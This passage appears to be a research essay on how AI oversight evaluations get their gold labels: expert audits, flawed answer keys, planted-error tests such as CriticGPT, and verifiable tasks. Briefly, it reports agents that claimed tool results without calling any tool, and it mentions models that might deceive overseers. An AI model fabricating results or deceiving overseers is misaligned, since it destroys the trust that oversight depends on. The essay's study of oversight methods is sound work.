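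Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. Only 23 of these claims were true, so an expert who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The experts would probably score higher on a normal mix of claims. If they accepted 90% of the true claims, they caught about 55% of the planted errors. Excluding the planted errors, Huang and colleagues found 27% of the claims in the test set unsupported. If those unsupported claims were as easy to catch as the planted errors, the same experts would be right about 81% of the time, but about one in six of the claims they approved would still be unsupported, which is a high error rate for gold labels.

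The 60.8% figure also depends on how much time experts have. The project used a little over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, including a separate validation set, or about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds of checking. Huang and colleagues say that one difficult claim can take hours, so experts might do better with more time. The figure also comes from few people, about five given 15 reports at three per expert.

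Having more experts label each claim would not necessarily have made the labels more accurate. In a pilot, second annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raises agreement without improving accuracy.

### Auditing instead of labeling

Huang and colleagues then had the experts revise their labels with a method they call audit-then-score. A fact-checking AI agent gives its own verdict on every claim and submits evidence where it disagrees with the current label. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons already recorded for the label and changes the label if the agent's case is stronger. The researchers score the agent only after this audit, using the updated labels.

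The experts went through three such rounds, each with a stronger agent. They didn't know how good the agents were. The researchers built DeepFact-Eval themselves and adapted SmolAgents, an existing agent.

| Round | What the experts did | Hidden claims labeled correctly | Claims needing expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Labeled alone | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | Audited SmolAgents, running GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
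| 2 | Audited DeepFact-Eval, running GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 |
| 3 | Audited DeepFact-Eval, running GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

The experts did get better at catching errors, and not just because of a lucky mix of claims. At the start they answered 87 claims correctly, so they caught at most 87 of the 120 planted errors. At the end they answered 130 correctly, so they caught at least 107.

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as one-shot labelers. But the experts also saw the same claims repeatedly, with better arguments from a better agent each round. The study had no comparison group that rechecked its own labels without AI, so it can't separate the effects of auditing, repetition and better arguments.

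In a breakdown of the experts' decisions whose totals match the first audit, the agent's own answers were right on 73% of the hidden claims and the experts' own answers on 61%, but the audited labels were right on 80%. When the agent was right and the expert wrong, the expert switched in 32 of 40 cases. When the agent was wrong and the expert had been right, the expert kept their answer in 19 of 23. This is good evidence that experts can tell a strong argument from a weak one, though nobody had built the agent to mislead them. In the 16 cases where both were wrong, the expert never found the right answer.

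Agents can also act as auditors. When one agent audited another, the result was always better than the audited agent's own verdicts. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing two separate attempts at a claim, whoever compares them. Huang and colleagues say that further progress depends on agents that find more evidence. If so, the 90.9% measures the experts and a GPT-5 agent together, and an expert working with a weaker agent should expect a lower score.

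Auditing also creates a circularity, because DeepFact-Eval was scored against labels it had helped to revise. It scored 83.4%, compared with 69.1% for the best rival, GPT-Researcher, which was not used to challenge labels. SmolAgents was used to challenge them but scored only 68.8%, so a role in the audit does not guarantee a high score. Still, Huang and colleagues recognize that labels can drift toward the challenger's way of reasoning, and they plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

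### Wrong answers in expert-written exams

Exam questions should be easier for experts to get right, since whoever writes the question also writes the answer. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field chose the official answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognized afterwards. Skilled people from other fields scored 34% with access to the web, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers also released a "diamond" set of 198 questions that both checking experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had not. When two experts independently choose the same option out of four, that is good evidence that it is right. But these questions were selected partly because both experts got them right, so the set can't be used to estimate how often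 experts agree.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 harder questions from specialists around the world for *Humanity's Last Exam*. They rejected submissions that leading AI models could answer. Expert reviewers then checked the rest, but did not have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

Filtering by difficulty also favors questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models fail all of these but only 20% of the other 950. The filter keeps the 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%. Reviewers would then have a few minutes per question to find those errors.

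Phan and colleagues later estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, rising to 25% if a single reviewer's dissent counts as disagreement. The research organization FutureHouse used people and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers with published literature. It judged about 29% incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The estimates cover similar subjects but differ partly because the two groups defined errors differently.

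The largest audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside experts examined every question, several AI models tried each one repeatedly, and in-house experts decided which questions to keep unchanged. Two expert teams then proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and the in-house experts chose the final version. *HLE-Verified* kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

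The 73% includes questions that may not have been wrong. Some revisions affected only the explanation, which is not scored, and many uncertain questions were in fields where the auditors could not settle the answer. The model scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 rose by 10 percentage points on the whole exam and by 38 on questions where the auditors changed the wording or the answer. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up about 26% of the exam. The same calculation for the other six models with published results gives between 24% and 29%.

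Correcting the errors raised every model's score on the whole exam but didn't change the ranking. All seven models also scored higher on the corrected questions than on the exam as a whole. The difficulty filter may have let in easier questions with wrong answers. But the auditors had also seen answers from AI models, and may have moved the official answers toward them. The higher scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

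### Doctors judging medical replies

Many medical judgments have no answer key. In HealthBench, an OpenAI test of medical chatbots, physicians decide whether a reply meets a given criterion. They agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, according to figures from the original paper cited in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026).

Their own analysis covers 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, mostly with two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Their actual agreement of about 78% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.38.

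Differences between physicians, such as how harshly they grade, explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so screening out individual annotators would do little to reduce disagreement here. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation to the particular case and equate it with noise in professional judgment. This overstates the noise because their model had no separate term for how good each reply was, so the 81.8% also includes the variation between good replies that every physician approved and bad ones that every physician rejected.

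Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps physicians can agree that a reply should admit uncertainty, but have to guess when a detail is missing. Clearer test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of it.

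Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies but disagreed about borderline ones. The same pattern appeared in a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, where agreement among pathologists was 75.3% overall but only 48% for borderline abnormalities. When two physicians disagree, there is no majority, so the developer has to bring in a third or drop the case. Dropping such cases makes the remaining labels look more reliable, but then the model isn't tested on the cases that physicians find hard.

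### Extending a few labels to many items

Expert time is expensive, so developers often train or instruct a model to copy a panel's labels and then use it to label everything else. Goldfarb and colleagues adjusted an automated judge until it reproduced the experts' labels, without changing the written standard. On new replies, the judge matched about 86% of the final neutrality labels, while the two experts had agreed with each other on about 87%.

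A judge's match rate with the panel can differ from its accuracy because the panel makes mistakes. Suppose the panel labels 90% of replies correctly and the judge matches the panel on 86% of all replies. The judge could then be right anywhere from 76% to 96% of the time, and the match rate alone doesn't show where in that range it falls. It is right 76% of the time if it departs from the panel only when the panel is right, and 96% if it corrects every one of the panel's mistakes. If its departures are unrelated to the panel's mistakes, it is right 79% of the time.

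Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their judge with two AI coding agents that had to devise their own way of rating sources. The judge's agreement with the experts on which sources were bad had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents. They conclude that encoding expert reasoning is essential. But the panel counted any commercial or informal source as bad, and the agents got neither that definition nor any labeled examples. The comparison shows that a model can't infer a panel's definitions from a short task description, but not that those definitions are better than the agents' own.

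The code-quality benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* has a weaker check. Engineers scored 15 directories and a model scored the other 39, but the researchers compared the model with the engineers only on the directories they had used to tune it. The model could easily be further off on the rest. The researchers could have tested this by having engineers score a few of the 39.

Small differences in error against such labels mean little. In one test, an AI optimizer replaced a code-quality judge's instructions with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing scores, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 everywhere, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. That 0.04 gain is much smaller than the model's average error of 0.3 on the directories used to tune it. Wrong labels can also do direct damage. In another test, a corrupted label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance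 rules because they contradicted it.

### The case for panels

Panels remain useful because experts can correct their labels later, and correcting takes less time than starting again. On the DeepFact test set, the initial labeling took 65.5% of the experts' time and the three audits together took 34.5%. Fewer claims were in dispute each time, and the experts already knew the reports.

Labels are easier to correct when the panel has written down its reasons. Huang and colleagues compared their agent's verdicts with SciFact, a set of scientific claims stored with the evidence for each label. One claim labeled as supported was that the gene CHEK2 has no association with breast cancer. But the evidence showed only that common variants had no convincing link, and a rare variant is known to raise the risk. Overall, the evidence did not support 12 of the 29 labels the agent disputed.

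ExpertQA, a dataset of expert judgments, does not include reasons for its individual labels. When experts reassessed 30 cases in which the agent disputed the label, without seeing either verdict, they agreed with the agent on 28. That suggests many labeling errors, but the experts could use AI tools, which may have led them to the agent's answer. Without the original reasons, Huang and colleagues could not settle many of the disputes.

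Written reasons also let outsiders question the auditors. One question in Humanity's Last Exam was about a technique in which a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. Test-takers had to say what share of the draft is accepted if both are the same model. The official answer was slightly less than all of it, because chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to all of it because they considered rounding a hardware fault that doesn't belong in the theory. An engineer who has run such a system might still prefer the original answer.

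## What can planted errors show about a reviewer?

Expert panels are expensive because someone has to work out the right answer to every item. A researcher can avoid most of that effort by deliberately adding an error to a piece of work that seems sound, then recording whether a reviewer finds it. The reviewer may be a person, a model, or a person working with a model. Most of DeepFact's hidden claims were planted errors.

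A programmer has to understand all 300 lines of a program to list every bug in it, but can plant one by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" and confirming that the program now reads past the end of a list. The planted bug is an error even if the program has others, so its label is still correct. But the label doesn't show whether a reviewer who finds this bug would also find natural errors, the ones that a model or person made without being asked to.

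### CriticGPT

The best-known use of planted errors in AI oversight is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, wanted to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They built most of their training data like this:

1. A contractor edited a ChatGPT answer to insert a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
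2. The contractor tried the bug on an existing model critic, which was supposed to miss it at least once in three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this.
3. The same contractor compared several critiques of the altered code. They scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it included the bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
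4. The researchers used the overall scores to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

For comparison, contractors from the same pool reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

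The researchers then tested the critics on natural bugs, which came from ChatGPT answers. During ordinary work, a contractor had rated each answer poorly and clearly described what was wrong with it. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural ones.

At least two reasons are possible, and the study can't separate them. The natural bugs were easier for people, since a person had already caught every one. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on inserted bugs. One version had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and on natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT without the special training. Neither set contained natural bugs that every contractor had missed, which are the ones that matter most for oversight.

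Contractors agreed fairly well about whether a critique mentioned a particular bug, and less well about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When they compared two critiques overall, they often disagreed on ordinary low-rated answers and agreed more on answers with inserted bugs. The written description of each inserted bug probably explains much of the difference, because it gave contractors something definite to look for. A natural bug can have one too, once somebody has found and described it.

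Models also reported many more nonexistent problems than people did. CriticGPT reported fewer than ChatGPT, and a contractor working with CriticGPT reported fewer still, though more than a contractor working alone. Models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones, both inserted and natural. Ranking reviewers by catch rate alone therefore favors those that report the most problems.

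In one of two further experiments without planted errors, CriticGPT looked for problems in training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique marked the answer down substantially 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. Some contractors may have deferred to a confident critique, but the result suggests that work that seems sound often has flaws.

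The other experiment paired two solutions to the same hard programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find these pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each, so a critic with more computing time might have done better.

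In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say that OpenAI's CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". OpenAI's newer reviewer can read a whole code repository and run the code. They judge it partly by what programmers do with its comments. Inside OpenAI, 52.7% of the comments led to a change in the code. This measure covers natural errors, but it can count mistaken comments that programmers acted on, and it leaves out every bug the reviewer missed.

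### Estimating how many errors remain

Software testers have also used planted errors since the 1970s to estimate how many bugs a program still contains. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) describes this method, known as error seeding. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and counting how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose a researcher plants 20 errors in a report, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 natural ones. If they found three quarters of the planted errors, they presumably found three quarters of the natural ones too, so there were 40 natural errors and 10 remain. In general,

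N = n / (r × s/S)

where N is the estimated number of natural errors, n is how many of them the reviewers found, and s/S is the share of planted errors they found. The remaining term, r, is how easy natural errors are to find compared with planted ones. The usual estimate assumes that r is 1. If natural errors are half as easy to find, r is 0.5, N rises to 80, and 50 errors remain instead of 10.

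The estimate is also subject to chance because only 20 errors were planted. Catching 15 of them is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%, which puts the total between about 34 and 56 even if r is 1. Planting more errors would narrow that range but would not help estimate r.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, provide data for estimating r directly. They work for a company whose software answers plain-language questions by writing database queries and withholds answers that fail its automatic checks. They took correct answers and planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, such as a table that doesn't exist or the wrong time period. The system withheld between 70% and 100% of each kind, and 89% overall, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers, so r was about 0.49.

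An error-seeding estimate would have been badly wrong here. The system withheld about 179 of the 410 natural wrong answers (43.7%). Dividing 179 by 0.89 gives an estimate of about 200, half the actual number. Even the 43.7% rate overstates the system's performance, because it also withheld 35.7% of correct answers. A model decided which answers were correct, and a rebuilt version of it changed about 9% of the labels, but an error of that size is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

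This is probably because Venkat and Anjali planted the kinds of error their checks were designed to catch. The model rarely invented tables in this test. They say a more typical failure is a valid query that answers a different question from the one the user asked.

### Evidence from software and airports

Software testers also use artificial faults to compare sets of tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and counts how many of these mutants fail the tests. The method assumes that tests which catch simple errors also catch complex ones.

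The evidence for this is mixed. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites a 2014 study by René Just and colleagues, which found that 73% of real faults were coupled to mutants, meaning roughly that tests able to expose the real fault also expose the mutant. The rest had no artificial counterpart. At least half of real faults involved more than two places in the code, whereas an ordinary mutant changes one. In 2018 Mike Papadakis and colleagues found that mutation scores predicted the detection of real faults only weakly when they compared test sets of the same size. Researchers use mutants anyway because they are easy to make. In one branch of software testing, *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) counted more than 55 studies that used artificial faults by the end of 2017, and 12 that used real ones.

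Many airport X-ray machines plant errors in live work by occasionally adding a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. They record whether the security officer notices. At many airports, European Union rules require officers who miss too many of these pictures to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 of these images from one European airport. The officers considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. The officers rated 65% of the images unrealistic when the weapon was added to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was added to a bag.

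Officers at that airport detected 88% of the artificial threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats the officers would detect. They think the scores can still show which officers are better, because officers who score well also do well on a certification test. That test doesn't measure how well officers detect real smuggled weapons either, because there are too few real cases to measure this.

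This suggests that planted errors are better for ranking reviewers than for estimating how much any reviewer misses. But even a ranking can be wrong if one reviewer was specially prepared for the planted errors, as CriticGPT was by its training and the database checks were by their design.

### How a test can mislead

Whoever plants the errors largely determines how many of them a reviewer will find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so easy that AI models quickly found nearly all of them, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting information. The best system then caught 71. That number is useful for comparing systems on the same papers, but a different choice of errors could have made it 50 or 95.

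#### Traces of the edit

A reviewer may notice that somebody has altered the work but not understand what is wrong with it. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, so the alterations probably left no crude traces. Larger models did better, but it's hard to say whether they had found traces or the bugs themselves.

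A better check is to make a harmless edit with the same tool and see whether the reviewer also reacts to it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, used this control when testing models that judge reasoning about images. They edited each image so that a false statement about it became true, and measured how often the judge's verdict changed. Correcting for reactions to the editing tool moved the scores by only about 0.03 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1.

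They also found the opposite problem, edits that a judge fails to register. On 22 science questions with unedited images, one model always preferred reasoning that described the image correctly to reasoning with a planted false description. Yet it scored 0 when the researchers edited the images instead. The model was clearly using the images, although the low score alone would suggest that it ignored them.

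#### Small slips and flawed reasoning

Changing a number, a name or a plus sign is easy, but planting a bad idea that runs through a whole argument is much harder. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that its work on CriticGPT covered errors that a critic can point out in one place, while real mistakes may be spread across an answer.

Conceptual errors seem harder for reviewers to find. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, planted conceptual defects in single steps of solutions. It counted a defect as caught only if a model judge flagged the altered step and did not flag the original version. By this strict count, the four judges caught at most about a third of the defects. Omissions can be even harder to find. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system found were deletions. One of them removed a paper's statement that it had reported every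 measure and exclusion.

Planted errors may be poor substitutes for natural ones even when the two match closely. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers took 100 multiplication problems that a model had got wrong and, at the point of the first mistake in each, generated 10,000 artificial errors. These included nearly all the model's own mistakes, yet training on such errors did not teach models to correct themselves. This shows that artificial errors can have the right content and still fail as substitutes, but the study tested training, so it doesn't prove that a reviewer's catch rate would differ.

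#### Too many errors, and uncounted false alarms

Litvak planted ten errors in every paper. Tests like this contain far more errors than most real work, so a reviewer's complaints are more likely to be correct in the test than in real use. Suppose a reviewer flags 75% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. If half the answers are flawed, 88% of the flagged answers are flawed. If only 2% are flawed, that figure drops to 13%, and people may stop reading the complaints. Human reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as experiments on visual search have found. This is one reason airports add artificial threats.

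Many tests don't measure false alarms. The system that caught 71 of Litvak's errors made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. Litvak suggests using catch rates to estimate how common each type of error is in real papers. If systems catch 10% of a type, the estimate is ten times the number they report. This is error seeding applied to one type at a time, and false alarms would inflate every estimate. Litvak points out that the method also fails when the catch rate is zero, because there are no detected errors to scale up.

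For a reviewer in daily use, false alarms can matter more than missed errors. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let their reviewer miss some bugs to reduce mistaken comments, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They also note that a test made of known bugs gives a stronger reviewer no credit for finding real bugs that nobody knew about.

### Attempts at better tests

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) address several of these problems together. They planted 357 errors, at three levels from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Each altered copy had at most four planted errors, and reviewers also received an unaltered copy of every paper. The best system caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Most systems had a false-alarm rate below 10%.

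Unaltered papers can still contain natural errors, so Zubeldia and colleagues used other models and computer checks to decide whether each complaint about these papers was justified. For complaints about mathematics, they used the checking module of Skepthical, a reviewer they had built and were comparing with the others. This could favor Skepthical, because its own complaints had already passed through that module.

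*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of reviewers who are right for the wrong reason. It collects long solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and recorded what was wrong with the flawed ones. The errors come from several sources. In one medical set, they are all natural mistakes by a model, while experts wrote the flawed solutions to a set of graduate-level science questions.

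The researchers scored reviewers separately on telling whether a solution is flawed and on naming the flaw. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed science solutions from sound ones, but worse at naming the flaw. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed this difference. In the medical set, the best model named the right flaw 80% of the time, compared with 34% for a single clinician.

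Models and human experts both did much worse on one set of arguments about computer programs. Each argument reached the right conclusion about whether a program worked, but for a bad reason. The best model identified the problem in 40% of them, and individual experts in 26%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The experts disagreed with each other, so some arguments may have had more than one reasonable diagnosis. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted flaws are somewhat artificial, and that a model trying to deceive its overseer might produce different flaws.

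Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, generate pairs of complete conversations instead of editing existing ones. They wanted to test models that grade customer-service agents on friendliness, clarity and whether they solved the customer's problem. Their program gives an AI agent two different instructions for the same task, for example to be warm in one conversation and cold in the other, and a gold label marks which conversation should be better. Two model judges then compare the conversations, and the program discards the pair if either judge's choice differs from the label.

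Before this filtering, the labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 73% of 150 pairs. Afterward, they matched on 85% of the 104 pairs that remained. Most of the improvement came from the first judge, which rejected 36 pairs, including 22 where the human majority also disagreed with the label. The method costs only about $24 for 1,000 pairs, and it leaves no edited passage for a grader to spot. But an agent told to be cold may exaggerate in a way that an accidentally unfriendly one would not.

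Chang and colleagues used the 1,000 pairs to test 25 models as graders. The best, Claude Opus 5, agreed with the labels 85% of the time. A grader that always matched the human majority would score about the same, because the labels match that majority 85% of the time. A score above that could mean that a grader agrees less with people and more with the models that filtered the data.

### What a planted moral error would be

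Friendliness is the closest any of these tests comes to a value judgment, and a survey of customers can check the friendliness labels. Moral verdicts are different, because reversing one introduces an error only if the original was right. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her sister that the sister's husband is having an affair. The chatbot advises her to tell, and a researcher reverses the advice. A reviewer who accepts the reversed reply may be careless, or may sincerely believe that the woman should stay out of it.

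Planting errors takes little work because the researcher only has to confirm that the edit made something wrong. On a moral question, the researcher must first decide which answer is right, so the test measures whether reviewers agree with the researcher. A developer who used such items to screen annotators would reject those who disagreed, as described earlier.

Some errors in a moral argument are errors whichever answer is right. The researcher could make the chatbot misstate what the woman wrote, or have it say in one paragraph that the sister has a right to know and in another that she doesn't. The researcher could also plant a breach of a written rule, such as a developer's instruction to mention both sides of a family dispute. The gold label would then record that the reply broke the rule, whether or not the rule is a good one. Omissions are less clear-cut. Deleting a sentence about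 the couple's children makes the reply worse only if the children's interests are important enough to mention, which is a moral judgment.

Reviewers who catch all of these errors have shown that they read carefully and notice contradictions. Good moral judgment probably requires both, but two reviewers with perfect scores could still give the woman opposite advice. The researcher could instead plant advice that almost everyone rejects, such as blackmailing the husband, but that would mostly catch reviewers who weren't reading.

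A harder test would borrow from *FindTheFlaws* and give reviewers a bad argument for a conclusion they already accept. For example, a reviewer who thinks the woman should tell her sister could read a reply that recommends telling because "people always find out in the end", but then describes a case in which nobody found out. The researcher wouldn't need to decide what the woman should do to score whether the reviewer notices the contradiction.

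## When can the task itself supply the right answer?

Some tasks don't need planted errors, because a mechanical procedure can check the whole answer. These verifiable tasks seem to avoid the need for people to judge other people's judgments. The table ranks four ways of checking, from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| What does the checking | What a pass guarantees | What people still choose |
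|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the assumptions | The statement to prove |
| Test suite | The program behaves as required on the tested inputs | Which inputs and behavior to test |
| Reference number | The result matches the number on file | The reference solution, units, conventions and tolerance |
| Exam key | The chosen option matches the one on file | The correct option, the alternatives and the wording |

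### Proofs and tests

A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a proof once someone has written the theorem and proof in a formal language. AI agents have recently solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and a well-known conjecture about percolation, as Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *TheoPhysEval*, and both results have formal proofs. Nobody has to trust the agents' reasoning, but mathematicians still have to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses the original problem. Suppose someone formalizes a claim about networks and accidentally requires every network to have both more than ten nodes and fewer than ten. No such network exists, so the checker will accept a proof of any claim about such networks.

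Test suites leave more to human choice because they only try some inputs. If every test of a sorting program uses a list that is already in order, a program that returns its input unchanged will pass. Tests of the finished code can also miss unsafe things an agent did while writing it, as Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*

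The checking program can also contain mistakes. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, audited a benchmark in which agents use simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In 360 of the 945 verifiable tasks, the stored list of correct actions contradicted the request the agent received. The software that generated the tasks picked details at random for the request, such as the number of days in a forecast, and then picked them again for the list. An agent asked for a five-day forecast could lose credit for looking up five days. The software also ignored conditions such as "if it is in stock".

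Gurram rebuilt the answer key from the requests. Agents completed 46.8% of tasks correctly by the rebuilt key and 27.5% by the original, but the ranking of the models changed little.

Human labels were no more reliable. Three annotators had judged 100 of the agents' runs and agreed very well (kappa 0.877), but they agreed because they all lacked the same information. They had worked from descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which left out the actual temperature. Gurram's checker disagreed with their majority on 18 of the 85 runs that both had scored. Gurram then compared those 18 with the simulator's output, which supported the checker in 16 cases and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had used no tool and had described a plausible result.

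### Reference numbers

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for unpublished research calculations whose answers are easy to check but hard to guess. Many of the answers were formulas, which can take many equivalent forms, and a model judging whether two formulas match would add its own errors. The researchers therefore supplied a value for every quantity and asked for a number.

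At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong than it had. When the researchers took these cases back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected the solutions, Astra's answers were right in all these cases, which brought its score to 49 of 50. Two other questions had not fully specified a convention, so the researchers accepted each convention the agents had used.

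This kind of check finds errors only where the agent and the physicist disagree. This limitation matters less here than in a multiple-choice exam, because two people who make independent mistakes in a long calculation will rarely arrive at the same number. But some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so their mistakes and the agents' may not be fully independent.

A matching number also doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is valid, as *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out. A developer who wants to reward good reasoning needs a person to read it, or a formal proof.

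Reference numbers work badly when a problem can be approached in different ways. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) compares models' results with those in papers on open-ended modeling problems. In one task, some papers reported an index of about 1,080, while the models reported the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the paper's own baseline would have scored zero. The audit concluded that many low scores came from the scale or scope of the reference, not modeling errors.

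Even when the reference is correct, a program that compares text too literally can reject right answers. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, gives the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" because the key has "4". Such errors can be very common with short written answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that a text-matching key rejected 37 to 39% of the right answers on one set of factual questions.

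### Wrong keys in MMLU

The same two researchers then looked for errors in MMLU, the exam benchmark that Bowman and colleagues used in their sandwiching trial. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they tested twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 of its questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same option and the answer key listed a different one. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the researchers could not settle the other six. One question was about what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. The key's answer was that both fall. The models chose the answer that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because GDP counts only what a country produces.

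The models' shared answer was correct on 61 of the 63 questions. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose yet another option for the second.

This search has a high success rate but misses most wrong keys. Experts who rechecked MMLU questions for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) had already corrected 85 of the 5,406 keys. The twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those 85 original keys, or 40%.

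The known errors allow an estimate of the total, as in error seeding. If the search caught 40% of all wrong keys and found 63, there are about 158 in total, or 2.9% of the questions. The real number is probably higher, because errors that experts notice easily are likely to be easy for models to notice too.

A wrong answer key can go undetected if a single model disagrees with the others. If each model independently has a 93% chance of answering a question correctly, all twelve do so only 42% of the time. Requiring only eleven of the twelve to agree would catch more of these errors but would also produce more false leads.

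The other way is for the models to make the same mistake as the key, so that they all score a point and nothing looks wrong. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions about official texts, such as EU regulations, that the authorities had published with an error and later corrected. When a model committed to one version, it chose the erroneous one 45% of the time, and on three questions all five models did. For instance, one EU rule on plastics that touch food had mistakenly made a test optional, and all five models still treated the test as optional. An examiner who relied on the uncorrected text would have written the same error into the key, and comparing the key with these models' answers would not reveal it.

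A model used as an auditor can have the same blind spot. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 medical exam questions. After a second review, its objections stood for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had failed, and for none of the 60 that all twelve had answered correctly. This is good evidence that questions every model fails tend to be bad questions, but much weaker evidence that the 60 keys are right, because the auditor may have learned the same mistakes as the models. Checking some of those 60 with doctors or primary sources would be a better test.

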